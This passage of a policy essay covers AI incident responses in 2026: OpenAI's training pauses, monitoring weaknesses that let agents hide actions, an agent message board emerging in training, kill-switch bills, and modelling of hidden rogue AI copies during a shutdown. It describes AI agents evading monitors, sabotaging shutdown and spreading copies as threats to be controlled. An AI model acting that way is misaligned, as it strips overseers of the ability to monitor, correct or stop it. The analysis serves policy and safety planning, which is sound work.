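One of those flaws was in Brotli, which much of the web uses to compress data. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. The pause therefore led to a repair that other companies also needed.

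In both cases OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue, and it announced the October restart three weeks later. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses at OpenAI in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

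Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026).

### Agreements and bills

On 14 September President Trump dismissed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown and described the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord fifteen days later. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

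Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, whose next exchange was due by November. All four of RAND's groups had wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before a crisis began. Such a channel would let American officials ask whether China was under attack too, which could prevent the worst mistake open to RAND's players, but it would not oblige either country to switch anything off.

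The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

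Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that could lead to an order, including an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or getting unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also count. Officials would have to match the order to the danger, perhaps by limiting computing power or disabling one capability before demanding a full shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives the department no switch of its own.

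A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. That penalty is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a system earning $500 million a year, but about 15 per cent of the daily revenue of one earning $50 billion a year. The largest companies could therefore afford to disobey for a while, though they would presumably also lose customers and allies if they did so openly.

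The bill has a serious gap because it might not apply to a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion, the event that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system the company offers to others. The intrusion began in a test of an unreleased model.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a different objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and he fears that companies would meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable, since even OpenAI's staff took hours to stop their own run in September. But it applies less to the duty to maintain a working shutdown system, which a company could use without waiting for an order.

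Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would let the companies decide when to use a kill switch. On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent to speed it through the Senate. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so Paul's objection is not evidence of how a majority would vote.

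| Measure | Binding? | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Signed on 29 September |
| US–China incident channel | No duty to shut anything down | Announced on 25 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, if passed | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes, if passed | Not passed; fast-track request blocked on 16 September |

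Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends in January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where he will have more influence because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November. Democrats also won majorities in both houses that month, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They would still need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, which takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI.

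### Fast action, but for how long?

One can read these months as evidence that incidents lead governments and companies to act. Within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had paused training twice, two members of Congress from opposing parties had written a shutdown law, and the US and China had agreed to discuss AI incidents. OpenAI also halted the release of its newest model over concerns that it might go rogue. It would probably have done less if it cared only about staying ahead.

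Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But these voters may have been worried about data centres' use of electricity and water rather than about rogue AI, so the poll is poor evidence that they would accept a long shutdown.

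The other reading is that the action was short and depended on the goodwill of companies in a race. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke in August of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere. Every leading company could give the same reason for keeping its own pause short. The action also came late. By OpenAI's account, its agents' message board emerged during training runs that began in May and June, but the company paused only after an attack on somebody else.

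A short pause can be enough. If OpenAI really had repaired its systems after 11 days, a twelfth would have achieved little. OpenAI stopped again a month after the August pause, which shows some willingness to pause repeatedly, but also that the August repairs had not been enough. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have kept its models off for six months if the repairs had taken that long while its rivals carried on.

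The events of 2026 therefore give more reason to expect that a response would be fast than that it would last. Britain kept fighting in Malaya for twelve years, but the war was cheap and Britain could see that it was winning. A search for hidden copies of an AI might produce no visible progress for months. The 2026 pauses were also easy in one important respect, because OpenAI's customers could keep using its products while its researchers stopped work.

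### Making a long shutdown bearable

Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue AI are hidden on machines that people need, and shutting down those machines stops all copying. If defenders then find and remove 60 per cent of the remaining copies each month, about 650 would be left after two weeks and 64 after three months, and it would take nearly eight months to get below one. A country that could manage without the machines for only two weeks would have to turn them back on with most of the copies still there.

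How long people could wait out a shutdown depends on what it takes away from them. RAND's players expected their emergency measures to seriously damage the economy and society, but could not estimate how much. Rand Paul, arguing against Kennedy's bill, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The bill might not require that, but a hospital that could no longer check prescriptions without an AI would be among the first to demand that the government switch the AI back on.

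The AI Kill Switch Act deals with part of this problem, because it could require developers to move services that depended on a suspended AI to a backup system or an earlier version of the same technology. An earlier version would probably be the quickest replacement, because the hospital's software already works with it, but it might share the fault that caused the emergency. A model from another company would be less likely to have that fault, but the hospital would need to have already tested it with its software.

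If officials had to close the data centres themselves, neither would help, and essential services would need equipment that runs locally or staff who could do the work by hand. The players in RAND's exercise wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and their questions about shutting down machines implied a need for manual controls. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet network, so officials would also need a separate way to talk to companies and foreign governments.

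Backups need practice because staff who never run a water plant by hand forget how, and a spare system may turn out to rely on the network it is supposed to replace. Drills like the one proposed for AI agents could test backups too, if an operator switched off the agent and had its staff work without it for a day or a week. The operator would learn what failed first, and officials would have a better idea of how long a real shutdown could last.

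Defenders could lift a shutdown in stages, much as Malaya's government relaxed food controls one district at a time. They could start by inspecting and restoring the machines that hospitals and power companies use. They would need to be very sure of the inspection, because a machine they wrongly declared clean could spread the AI again.

All this costs money every year, and a company that pays for idle equipment is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Companies will probably do too little unless a law, an insurer or a large customer requires it. The spending is easier to justify because the same backups would help after an ordinary power failure or an attack by human hackers. As with the other steps that RAND's players favoured regardless of who was to blame, the case for backups doesn't depend on a correct forecast about rogue AI.

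Resilience would not help defenders find hidden copies of the AI, and a complete shutdown might make the search harder. In every run of RAND's exercise, some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and they wanted plans to keep developing it during the crisis. Defenders would therefore have to keep some AI systems running while telling everyone else to do without them. They would have to check these systems beforehand and run them on machines the rogue AI could not reach.
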